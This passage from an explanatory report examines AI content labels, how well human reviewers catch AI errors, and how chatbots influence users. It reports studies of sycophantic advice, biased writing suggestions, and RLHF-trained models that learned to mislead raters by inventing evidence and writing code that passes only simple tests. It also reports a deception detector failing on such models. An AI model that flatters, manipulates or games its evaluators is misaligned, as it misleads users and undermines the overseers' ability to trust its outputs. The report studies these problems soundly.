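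Automatic labels can also be wrong. TikTok, Instagram and YouTube have put AI labels on work by creators who pride themselves on not using AI, according to YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026). Only two of the platforms that Gao and colleagues studied, Pinterest and Vimeo, described a way to appeal against a mistaken label. A platform that set its software to catch every fake would mislabel more real videos, so more creators would need a way to appeal.

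TikTok's own figure of more than 3 billion tagged videos doesn't show what share of AI-made videos it labelled, though it sounds more impressive than the audit results. According to Hamit, the figure includes creators' own disclosures as well as automatic detection. Three billion would be 75% of the total if users had posted 4 billion AI-made videos, but only 25% if they had posted 12 billion. TikTok itself would struggle to work out the true share, because it cannot count AI-made videos that it fails to recognise.

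Large platforms must send their moderation decisions to a public EU database, but *Drowning in AI Slop* found no way to search it for labelling decisions. Only Instagram and X seemed to use the database's tag for synthetic media.

### Labels that are easy to overlook

A platform can recognise the flood video and still put the label where Priya won't see it. In August 2026, Instagram and YouTube showed some AI labels only in a post's description, one or two clicks away from the video. Creators' own disclosures can be just as easy to miss. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, an audit from June 2025, found that TikTok users often put theirs in a long list of hashtags.

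Michael Wessel, one of the researchers behind the Instagram engagement experiments, thinks many platforms make their labels discreet on purpose. In an article from Copenhagen Business School, he argues that such labels let platforms meet transparency requirements but are unlikely to be noticed. The experiments found that labels reduce engagement, which gives platforms a motive, but he did not measure whether they act on it.

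Wessel also cites figures from Meta, which he reads as showing that only about 0.006% of users, or six in 100,000, engaged with the company's AI labels. If engaging means tapping on the label, many more people may have read it and scrolled on. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how many people noticed the labels, although it suggests that hardly anyone wanted further details.

Some labels are becoming easier to see. YouTube announced in May 2026 that it would put labels directly below ordinary videos and over the picture in Shorts, its short vertical videos. Priya would be more likely to see a label over the picture of the floodwater than one in a description she never opens.

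Even a visible watermark may not stop people from believing that an AI-made video is real. *AI Labels Don't Tell Consumers Whether An Ad's Claims Are Real* describes three AI-made clips from October 2025 that seemed to show police detaining and pepper-spraying protesters. The clips attracted millions of views, and people cited them as evidence that the events had happened, despite the visible watermarks. Chakrabarti, who wrote the article in a personal capacity but works on advertising labels at Meta, adds that a general AI label does not identify which part of a video is invented, so an advertisement with an AI-made background can get the same label as one with an invented doctor.

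### How the losses add up

The example below uses assumed percentages, not measured ones, to show how quickly labels disappear when some are lost at each step. Suppose people watch AI-made videos 1,000 times in total, and every video gets the same number of views.

| Step | Assumed share | Viewings left |
|---|---|---|
| The generator marks the video | 80% | 800 |
| The mark survives copying and editing | 60% | 480 |
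| The platform shows a label | 50% | 240 |
| The viewer notices the label | 50% | 120 |

Viewers therefore notice a label in only 12% of viewings, even though no single step fails more than half the time. Making every generator mark its videos would raise that share to just 15%. If platforms instead showed a label for every mark that survived, it would reach 24%. Even if each of the four steps succeeded 90% of the time, viewers would notice no label in about a third of viewings.

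After the first three steps in this example, 24% of videos carry a label, compared with 33% of deepfakes in the August audit. Real platforms can do better than the calculation suggests because creators sometimes add labels themselves and detection software can recognise a video that has lost its mark. The assumption about viewers is the least certain. If half of viewers noticed the labels in the August audit, they would have seen and noticed a label in about one in six deepfake viewings, provided labelled and unlabelled videos attracted similar audiences.

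### Recognising AI content without a label

Without a label, Priya has to judge the flood video by eye, and she would probably do little better than guessing. Creative Bloq's *AI video is entering a truly troubling era* cites a London School of Economics experiment in which the average person correctly identified fake videos about 60% of the time. It also cites a study of more than 2,000 people in which only 0.1% could consistently tell real images and videos from deepfakes.

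The second figure may understate people's ability, because consistency is a demanding standard. Someone with an 80% chance of judging each video correctly would get ten in a row right only about 11% of the time. Both results come second-hand from a magazine article, and AI video has improved since. People also mistake real images for AI-generated ones, as many readers in Adena and colleagues' newsletter experiment did with a photograph.

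Warning people about deepfakes does not seem to solve the problem. The general warning that Clark and Lewandowsky tested did not significantly help viewers recognise the fake bribe video, perhaps because it told them that deepfakes exist, which many probably knew, but not how to identify one.

Asking a chatbot instead may not help Priya either. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a test in which the media analysis company NewsGuard gave three chatbots 20 videos from OpenAI's Sora generator with the visible watermarks removed. Grok failed to recognise 95% of them as AI-made, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. With the watermarks in place, Gemini recognised every video and ChatGPT missed only 7.5%, so the chatbots seem to have relied heavily on watermarks that a careful viewer could also have spotted.

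That test took place in January 2026, and OpenAI closed the Sora app in March, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Video After Sora*. Newer chatbots may do better, especially if they can check for hidden marks. Gemini can now look for both SynthID and Content Credentials. But if it finds neither in the flood video, Priya still won't know whether the station is under water, so she would do better to check with the railway company.

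## When do human reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes?

Many AI labels never reach viewers, so it matters whether a person catches the problem first. EU law relies on human reviewers both when it requires oversight of high-risk systems and when it exempts reviewed text from labelling. But reviewers are prone to automation bias. According to the World Economic Forum article, professional pilots in flight simulators made errors about 55% of the time even when they had access to information that would have revealed the fault.

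Newer experiments with teachers, doctors and online workers show that automation bias varies widely. People catch some kinds of error most of the time but miss others more than half the time.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a company's chatbot drafts 10,000 messages, 100 of them manipulative, and an employee reads them all before they go out. The prevalence, or share of messages that are manipulative, is 1%. The employee's hit rate is the share of manipulative messages she flags, and her false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable messages she flags. The table is based on an assumed hit rate of 70% and an assumed false-alarm rate of 5%.

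| | She flags it | She lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 messages, 100 of them manipulative, and correctly judges 70% of the manipulative messages and 95% of the acceptable ones. Only about one in eight of her flags is right (70 out of 565), because so few of the messages are manipulative. If 1,000 of them were, she would catch 700 and raise 450 false alarms, so about three flags in five would be right.

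A manager who keeps finding that the flags are wrong may stop acting on them. Improving the hit rate to 90% would raise the share of flags that are right only from 12% to about 15%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to about 41%.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer when problems are rare. This employee judges about 95% of messages correctly, but someone who approved every message without reading it would score 99%. A company that reports only how often its reviewers agree with the AI system therefore reveals very little about what they miss.

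### Teachers who let a harsh grade stand

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to check a grade that was plainly wrong. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was harsh for some teachers, whose exercise had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and lenient for the others, whose exercise had only one and deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers in each group that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. The teachers then graded the exercise themselves.

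A teacher who accepted the 5 would be three points off the fair grade. The table shows how far off the teachers were on average.

| Original grade | Gap when a colleague had given it | Gap when an AI system had given it |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as age and experience, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap for harsh grades by 0.3 points, or 22%. Without the full adjustment, the averages differed by 0.2 points, or about 14%. The researchers detected no effect on lenient grades, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

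The AI label also explains only a small part of the teachers' errors. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade still ended up 1.4 points from the fair one, even though they had the list of correct answers. Teachers did worse on lenient grades, whether they thought an AI or a colleague had given them. Much of the error seems to come from people staying close to any number they are shown, which would also happen with a human first marker.

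The label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or were confident with technology. It had no detectable effect on older teachers or those less confident with technology, though the differences between some of these groups could be due to chance. The affected groups are ones an employer might pick to supervise an AI system.

Goulas and colleagues also asked the teachers what they thought of the original grader. Their answers suggest that strictness made the AI system seem more competent, and this perception accounted for almost three-quarters of the label's effect in the statistical analysis. But the teachers answered after grading, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

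If the pattern holds elsewhere, it would hurt people who depend on a reviewer to overturn a refusal. A loan officer, for example, might trust a rejection from software more than one from a colleague. However, the experiment tested only grading, and its results did not affect any student's marks. Real essays also don't come with a list of correct answers.

### Checking figures from company reports

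*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; since published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*) reports an experiment in which 2,784 online workers in the United States did a more ordinary checking job. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted from it, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, modelling the wrong ones on mistakes that language models make. They scored the workers' answers on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

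People caught some types of mistake far more often than others. They caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although those rules were printed on every screen. In another table, the figure was correct, but only 21% of people accepted it. To recognise that it was correct, they had to know that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways.

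Anyone can compare a figure with a table, but they need to understand the subject to decide whether it is the right kind of figure. Most of these workers had only a short tutorial.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those sceptical of AI caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall than those enthusiastic about it. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. These results don't prove that scepticism improved performance, since sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

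Sceptics also rejected more figures that were correct. This did little harm in a test where more than half the figures were wrong, but it could do much more where mistakes are rare. Suppose a sceptical reviewer of the 10,000 chatbot messages flags 80% of the manipulative ones instead of 70%, and 10% of the acceptable ones instead of 5%. She catches 10 more manipulative messages but raises 495 more false alarms.

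Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer figures and let more mistakes through, presumably to save effort. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. The same thing could happen at a company that makes reviewers explain every rejection but lets them approve a message with one click. Asking for a short reason for either decision would remove the incentive to approve.

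A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. Participants may already have been doing their best, or they may have thought the bonus was too small or too hard to win.

### Are people and AI better together?

Before these experiments, the best-known evidence was *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

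The average conceals two opposite patterns. Where people were better than the AI system at a task, the combination usually beat both. Where the AI system was better, adding a person made the result worse than leaving the system alone. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
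| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI system's answer. For example, someone who knows birds can tell when the system has confused two species, but someone who can hardly recognise a fake review has no basis for deciding when the system is wrong about one.

The same researchers have since automated their review. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found and read the studies and extracted the results. The October 2026 version covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Much as in that review, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people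 alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task.

The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. The evidence on how well human reviewers catch AI mistakes now depends partly on work done by AI and checked by people only in small samples.

These averages don't directly measure oversight. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy by changing correct answers might still be worth having if she stops one disastrous message a year. Where the law or basic fairness requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is between that person using AI and working alone, and AI does help on average.

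People can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI system's predictions, extra information about the case, or both. The extra information improved their performance, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgment, though both may rest on the same features of a scan and be misled by the same shadow. Agreement between the two is then weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

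### Why vigilance costs more as AI gets better

A reviewer who rarely finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School built an economic model of this, and *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises their model.

In the generalised model, an AI system gives a wrong answer with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 1. Effort costs her *c(e)*, and if there is a mistake she catches it with probability *q(e)*. The final answer is wrong only if the AI system makes a mistake and she misses it, so it is right with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q(e)*). Her employer cannot see how hard she tries, but can check whether answers are right and pay her *R* for each one that is.

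Her effort then adds *R* × *p* × *q(e)* to her expected pay, an amount that shrinks as the AI system improves. In the simple case where *q(e)* = *e* and *c(e)* = *e*²/2, the reviewer does best by choosing *e* = *Rp*, so an employer who wants an effort of 0.7 has to pay 0.7/*p* for each right answer. That is 7 units if the AI system is wrong one time in ten and 70 units if it is wrong one time in a hundred. In both cases, about a quarter of a unit would be enough to compensate her for the effort, and most of what she is paid is for answers that would have been right without it.

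Yin and colleagues prove that as long as pay depends only on whether answers are right, the amount needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as mistakes become rarer. Bonuses for high overall accuracy, random spot checks and comparisons with other reviewers may slow this increase but do not prevent it.

According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company might reasonably respond to the cost of keeping a reviewer attentive by delaying its use of the better AI system, using it without a reviewer, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps people alert. It might also keep a reviewer but pay them too little to stay attentive, which satisfies a rule requiring a human in the loop without protecting anyone.

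The model leaves out pride, conscience and the fear of being sued, which make some people careful without a bonus. It also assumes that reviewers miss errors because they don't try hard enough. The workers who missed the rule-based errors in the emissions tables may have tried hard but not understood the rules, in which case better pay would not have helped.

The theory that better AI makes people careless is more developed than the direct evidence for it. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications and gave some of the recruiters algorithmic recommendations. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a popular account that recruiters with high-quality AI became lazy and did worse than those with low-quality AI or none, but questions how to interpret the result. The recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical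 ability from data that did not make it obvious, which is not quite how companies usually screen applicants.

### What a reviewer needs

To catch an AI system's mistakes, a reviewer needs independent evidence to compare with its output. The emissions workers had the original table, and the radiologists did better when they had information beyond the software's prediction. An employee who reads the chatbot's message "former members pay double to rejoin" cannot tell that it is false unless she can look up the gym's prices.

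Expertise helps, as the bird experiment suggests, but a professional title does not guarantee it. In a Spanish-led study described by Digital Health Insights, doctors had evidence that patients recovered just as often without a treatment, but they continued to believe it worked, apparently because they relied on an AI system's classification of the patients. Their results closely resembled those of lay people in an earlier study, so medical training did not seem to help them notice the system's errors.

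**Time** is often the first thing reviewers run short of. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, has pointed out that the people who oversee decisions to ban Gmail accounts have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Reviewing the 10,000 chatbot messages at a minute each would take one employee more than four working weeks. In the emissions study, people who took longer were more accurate after the researchers allowed for other differences, but they also rejected more correct figures.

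Participants in these experiments had the authority to overrule the AI system and could do so without being penalized. The experiments therefore probably overstate how well review works where the employer profits from the system's mistakes.

Reviewers tend to get more feedback about false alarms than about misses. When the employee blocks an acceptable message, a colleague may complain that a customer has had no reply, but if she lets a manipulative one through, the customer may never realise it and nobody tells her. Because she hears about some of her 495 false alarms and none of her 30 misses, she may conclude that she ought to be less strict.

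**Errors must be common enough to hold the reviewer's attention.** This is the hardest condition to meet, because companies rightly try to make errors rare. In the emissions experiment, four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so participants had far more reason to stay alert than most real reviewers do.

### Tests of possible remedies

One remedy is to have people judge for themselves before they see the AI system's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other designs that make people stop and think, such as making them wait for the AI system's suggestion. Participants who used these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than those who immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so employers may struggle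 to get staff to keep using them.

Judging first works well when software scores each message for signs of manipulation, because the company can hide the score until the reviewer has read the message. It is harder when the AI system wrote the message. The reviewer could write down what an honest reply to the customer would say and then compare it with the AI's message, but that takes much longer.

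Planting errors addresses the problems of both rarity and feedback. Yin and colleagues propose that the employer secretly give some tasks a wrong AI answer and pay the reviewer a bonus each time she corrects one. Her reward for effort then depends on how many errors the employer plants, not on how many the AI system makes. In the simple case above, planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying 14 units for each one she corrects would produce the same effort of 0.7. This would cost about half a unit per task on average, compared with almost 70 under the first scheme when the AI system is wrong one time in a hundred.

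That guarantee is mathematical, and it assumes that the reviewer works out what each level of effort will earn her and cannot tell the planted errors from the real ones. The emissions experiment gives a rough idea of how less calculating people might behave. Showing participants three wrong figures in a row at the start did not make them significantly better at catching later ones, and the bonus did not help either. But that bonus went only to the top tenth, whereas the proposal rewards every correction.

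Even if planted errors did not motivate reviewers, they would let the employer measure how often reviewers catch errors. The employer could plant 50 manipulative messages in a month, count how many the reviewer caught, and remove the rest before they reached a customer.

Another approach is to give people fewer cases to review. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when the AI system was confident. The best arrangement in their experiment let the system decide those cases alone and gave people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the work this way. Wharton similarly recommends AI systems that are predictably good at some tasks and bad at others, so that people know which tasks to check. The weakness of both ideas is that no person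 would see the mistakes the system makes confidently.

Training is the most popular remedy but has the least evidence here. Megalokonomou thinks people need to know when their own judgement is likely to fail, not just that AI can be wrong. She and her colleagues are developing a course for teachers.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot perform this oversight, and that the policies make matters worse by creating a false sense of security. An agency that might have hesitated to use a faulty or controversial algorithm can adopt it by promising that a person will check the results.

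The promise of human review also changes who gets the blame. Suppose a benefits office buys software that wrongly accuses claimants of fraud, and a caseworker with 80 files a day approves the accusations. When the errors come to light, the vendor can say that its software only made recommendations, and the office can blame the caseworker for missing them. The people who chose the software and set her workload escape responsibility.

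Green would make the institution responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Poor review may be a reason to improve its design rather than give up on reviewers. Results differ too much between tasks for human nature to be the only problem. The same people who caught 31% of one kind of error caught 82% of another, and proper training might have helped them catch more of the first kind. An employer can also change the workload, the form and the order in which reviewers see information. Green considers some of these improvements, including having people judge before they see the algorithm's answer, but doubts that they would be enough.

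The two positions are closer than they seem. Anyone who believes in better design should be willing to test it before relying on it, which is much of what Green asks for. Testing would also show whether a tool is too unreliable for any reviewer to make safe.

Even with better design, a reviewer who catches 90% of the problems can still be blamed for the other 10%, including those the company could have prevented by fixing the system. To prevent this, the law would have to hold the company responsible for the system whether or not an employee had approved the output. Green's remedy also suits government better than business, since the public would not be expected to vote on a gym's chatbot, but a regulator could still ask the gym what share of problems its reviewers catch.

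### From wrong figures to manipulative messages

Nearly all of this evidence concerns mistakes with a known right answer, such as a grade that should have been 8 or an emissions figure taken from the wrong column. A reviewer checking for manipulation rarely has a right answer to look up. For example, the chatbot's question to Daniel about the mirror contains no fact to check.

The closest comparison is probably the rule-based errors, where people had to understand and apply a definition, and missed about two-thirds of the errors. Those workers at least had an agreed set of rules. The fake hotel reviews are also relevant because they were written to mislead, and people judging them on their own did only slightly better than chance. Humanities teachers, who are used to less definite standards, deferred to the harsh AI grade more than science teachers did, though the experiment gave both groups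 a definite answer.

Reviewers might still catch crude manipulation, such as an AI companion saying it will wait alone in the dark, about as reliably as they catch a wrong digit. In Campbell and Kirmani's experiments, onlookers were more likely than busy customers to suspect a salesperson's flattery. A reviewer is an onlooker, at least until the system begins to influence her too. She may also recognize a cruel message without needing a definition.

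Subtler cases would be harder to catch because the evidence may not be in the message. A reviewer who doesn't know about Daniel's divorce might pass the question about the mirror as small talk. If a chatbot makes a child dependent through months of affectionate remarks, a reviewer who reads a random sample of them may find nothing to flag. Showing reviewers the customer's history, or how often people stay after each type of reply, would probably help more than telling them to be vigilant.

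Testing reviewers with planted errors is harder when the error is manipulation. An employer can be sure that a planted figure is wrong, but two sensible people may disagree about whether a planted message is manipulative or merely persuasive. The employer would have to start with messages that several people had independently judged manipulative, and these would tend to be the obvious ones. A reviewer could then score 90% on the test and still miss most of the subtle manipulation in real messages.

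## When the person in the loop is the one being influenced

Manipulation can impair the judgement people need to notice it, whereas a wrong digit in an emissions table doesn't make the person checking it worse at reading digits. If Ruth's companion app makes her feel guilty about leaving, the guilt also makes the app's reply seem like a fair complaint. An outsider might spot the problem at once, but usually nobody else reads a private conversation, so Ruth is the only one who can check it.

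### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

The experiment on biased writing suggestions in Bengio and colleagues' review shows how little people may notice an AI's influence on them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds of them had a GPT-3 assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused and had hidden instructions to argue for one side. The rest wrote without help.

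After writing, 45% of the people whose assistant had favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The assistant that was critical of social media moved opinion by a similar amount in the other direction. Bengio and colleagues give the shift as 13 points, but the gap in these survey answers is 10.

On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. Yet only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and only 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced. People who agree with a slanted sentence have little reason to examine it. The researchers asked about earlier opinions only at the end, so they may have put some people in the wrong group.

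A follow-up study of more than 2,500 people, published in March 2026, covered other issues, such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. People who saw biased suggestions, including those who accepted none of them, ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that his team had warned people about the bias before and after they wrote, and that "nothing helped".

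Warnings seem to work somewhat better against ordinary errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which people classified images by their mix of dark and light cells, with advice from a system that was always wrong about one type of image. In the first phase, people who knew the system could make mistakes were wrong on those images almost as often as people who didn't (32% against 35%). In the second phase, the gap widened to 15% against 24%. These participants could check the advice by looking at the cells, but someone writing about the death penalty has no similar way to check it.

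### From one writer to a whole network

A biased edit can also influence people who never use AI. In their May 2026 paper, Tsirtsis and colleagues found that language models shifted the opinions in posts they were only supposed to improve. The main results include only rewrites that stayed on the author's side of the issue, because an author would probably reject one that contradicted their view. An author could easily let the remaining shifts through. For example, a post firmly against gun control might come back a little milder, and its author might publish it because it reads better.

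The researchers then modelled what could happen if many people did this. In the model, an opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). People repeatedly update their opinions by averaging the one they started with and the ones they see in other people's posts:

new opinion = *λ* × original opinion + (1 − *λ*) × average opinion in the posts they see

Here *λ* is a person's stubbornness. The AI system edits the posts before anyone sees them. In the simplest version, it moves every opinion a fixed fraction of the way towards its own position. Mathematically, this is like giving everyone an extra acquaintance who never changes their mind.

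Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.40 and the AI system moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.80. The average post then expresses an opinion of 0.44. Readers absorb part of that shift, their next posts reflect it, and the AI system edits those posts too. If everyone is equally stubborn and has equal influence, the average opinion settles at about 0.48 with a *λ* of 0.3. With a *λ* of 0.1, it settles at about 0.59, so the group has moved from leaning against the idea to leaning towards it.

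Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated a real network of about 80,000 Twitter accounts, using the biases they had measured in one model. The long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times as large as the bias from a single round of editing. These simulations suggest how a small bias could grow, but they don't show that this has happened among real people. The main version also assumes that anyone who uses the AI tool uses it for every post.

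The context that a platform adds to posts can influence readers too. X has an "Explain this post" button that uses the chatbot Grok. Researchers ran X's published instructions on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok's claims supported the pro-choice posts 35% of the time and the pro-life posts more than half the time. Most of the difference came from one instruction, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". A reader who presses the button sees three claims, which are too few to reveal a pattern that took 1,170 claims to establish.

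### Advice that takes the user's side

People often ask for advice because they want an outside view of their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than humans did. In an example reported by The Decoder, one person asked whether it was all right to have left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top-rated human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

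An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes how such advice affected 800 people who each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot. The researchers instructed one version to treat whatever the user had done as justified, and another to treat it as unjustified. After eight rounds, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

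These people rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Users of the two versions were about equally likely to describe their chatbot as objective or fair. The flattering version mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. That omission is hard for the user to notice, because everything the chatbot says about the user's own feelings may be true.

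The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison chatbot was not neutral. Some of the gap may come from that chatbot criticising people rather than from the other flattering them. The researchers also measured people's intentions straight after the chat and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

### Does knowing about AI protect people?

Familiarity with AI may not protect people from being influenced by it. Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference in the effects of chatbot flattery between people who used AI a lot and people who used it little, or between those with more and less knowledge of AI models. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people who knew about AI or used it often were just as likely to be deceived as anyone else. Teaching people about AI may not help much either. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru in which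 a short lesson in AI literacy did not make people rely less on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

More specific warnings can help. DiGiuseppe and Robison made ChatGPT less persuasive by telling people that it favoured the opposing party, and a vaguer message about bias had a smaller effect. People who know only that AI can be biased don't know which of its sentences to doubt. Even a specific warning may fail when the chatbot tells people what they want to hear, since warnings about flattery lowered trust in the chatbot without clearly reducing its influence.

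### How the problem enters training

Companies rely on human judgement to train chatbots, so weaknesses in that judgement can end up in the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people rate a chatbot's answers or choose the better of two. The company trains a second model to predict these judgements, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well. This method rewards approval, even if the company wants accurate answers. If raters can't tell a correct answer from one that is only convincing, the chatbot can improve its score by becoming more convincing.

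Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how far approval and accuracy can diverge in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long passages or to write computer programs. Human evaluators then judged output from before and after this training without knowing which was which. The evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

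Training raised approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but hardly improved accuracy. When the training used ratings of similar answers, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. Neither model had been told to mislead anyone, but the one answering questions learned to defend wrong answers by inventing evidence or choosing it selectively, and the programming model learned to write code that passed the simple tests people tended to run but still contained mistakes.

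Those models were small even for 2024, and raters with more time might have caught more errors. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the incentive persists. The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred flattering answers, so a company that trained a chatbot on their ratings would make it more flattering. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. According to Bengio and colleagues, training models on whether they had convinced the user made them more persuasive. Wen and colleagues measured how often their models misled raters, but none of these other results measures that for a current model.

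### Checks from outside the conversation

A second person can notice things the user misses. Jakesch and colleagues showed individual sentences from their biased assistant to independent raters, who judged that 86% of the complete sentences argued for the intended side. Most of the people writing with the assistant thought its suggestions were balanced. The raters had an easier task, since they only had to say which side each sentence took, without writing anything themselves.

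It is less clear how much the second person should see. If Ruth's sister hasn't read the conversation, the app can't influence her directly, but she has to rely on Ruth's account, which the app may already have shaped. If she reads the messages, she can see how the app made Ruth feel guilty, but its arguments may also affect her. She could form an opinion before reading the messages. But some people use a companion app because they don't want to discuss their problems with their family.

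People can also act as their own second opinion by recording what they think before they ask an AI. Naaman does this. Software can enforce the habit. *Borrowed or kept?* describes a writing tool that hides the AI assistant until the user has submitted a position and an outline. But people who answer first can still be influenced. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed about a third of their answers when the AI disagreed and almost none when it agreed.

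**A cooling-off period** before a costly decision would help if the influence faded during the wait. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, more than a third of the effect of a political conversation remained after a month, so a two-week pause might not remove it. Guilt may fade faster than the effect of an argument, but Ruth would still be talking to the app every night while she waited. New information might make the pause more useful, although in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, learning which books were sponsored made only a small difference to book buyers.

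A separate AI system could flag pressure tactics during a live conversation faster than any human could. It would probably do best with obvious cases. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label whether answers endorsed the user's behaviour, and checked its labels against human judgements. GPT-4o reliably distinguished open endorsement from open disagreement, but not implied endorsement from a neutral answer.

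A detector that does very well in a test can also fail on manipulation that nobody planned. Wen and colleagues tried a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had found it almost perfect at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did no better than chance on models that had learned to mislead their raters without anyone intending it.

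A second AI system may also share the first one's bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different families mostly slanted posts in similar directions, so a checker might rate a slanted text as balanced. A checker on Daniel's phone would have access only to his conversations, and some biases, like the one in Grok's explanations, can be detected only by comparing hundreds of answers.

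## Can manipulation be proved and the law enforced?

Ruth sees only her own conversations with her companion app, but an authority can demand records of thousands of conversations and compare how people reacted to different replies. Yet no authority appears to have publicly brought a manipulation case under the EU's ban on manipulative AI as of early December 2026, nearly two years after the ban took effect. Governments and families have taken chatbot companies to court, but mostly over privacy, child safety or misleading claims.

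### What an authority has to prove

To win a case under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, an authority needs evidence of the technique, the distorted decision, actual or likely significant harm, and a plausible link between them. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that every element is required, so shocking messages can't make up for weak evidence of harm.

The evidence for each element is in a different place. Ruth has the message on her phone. The company knows how many people cancelled after getting a message like it. Her doctor may know that she is depressed, but not whether the app caused it, because people who are already depressed may be more likely to use companion apps.

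### What Google DeepMind measured

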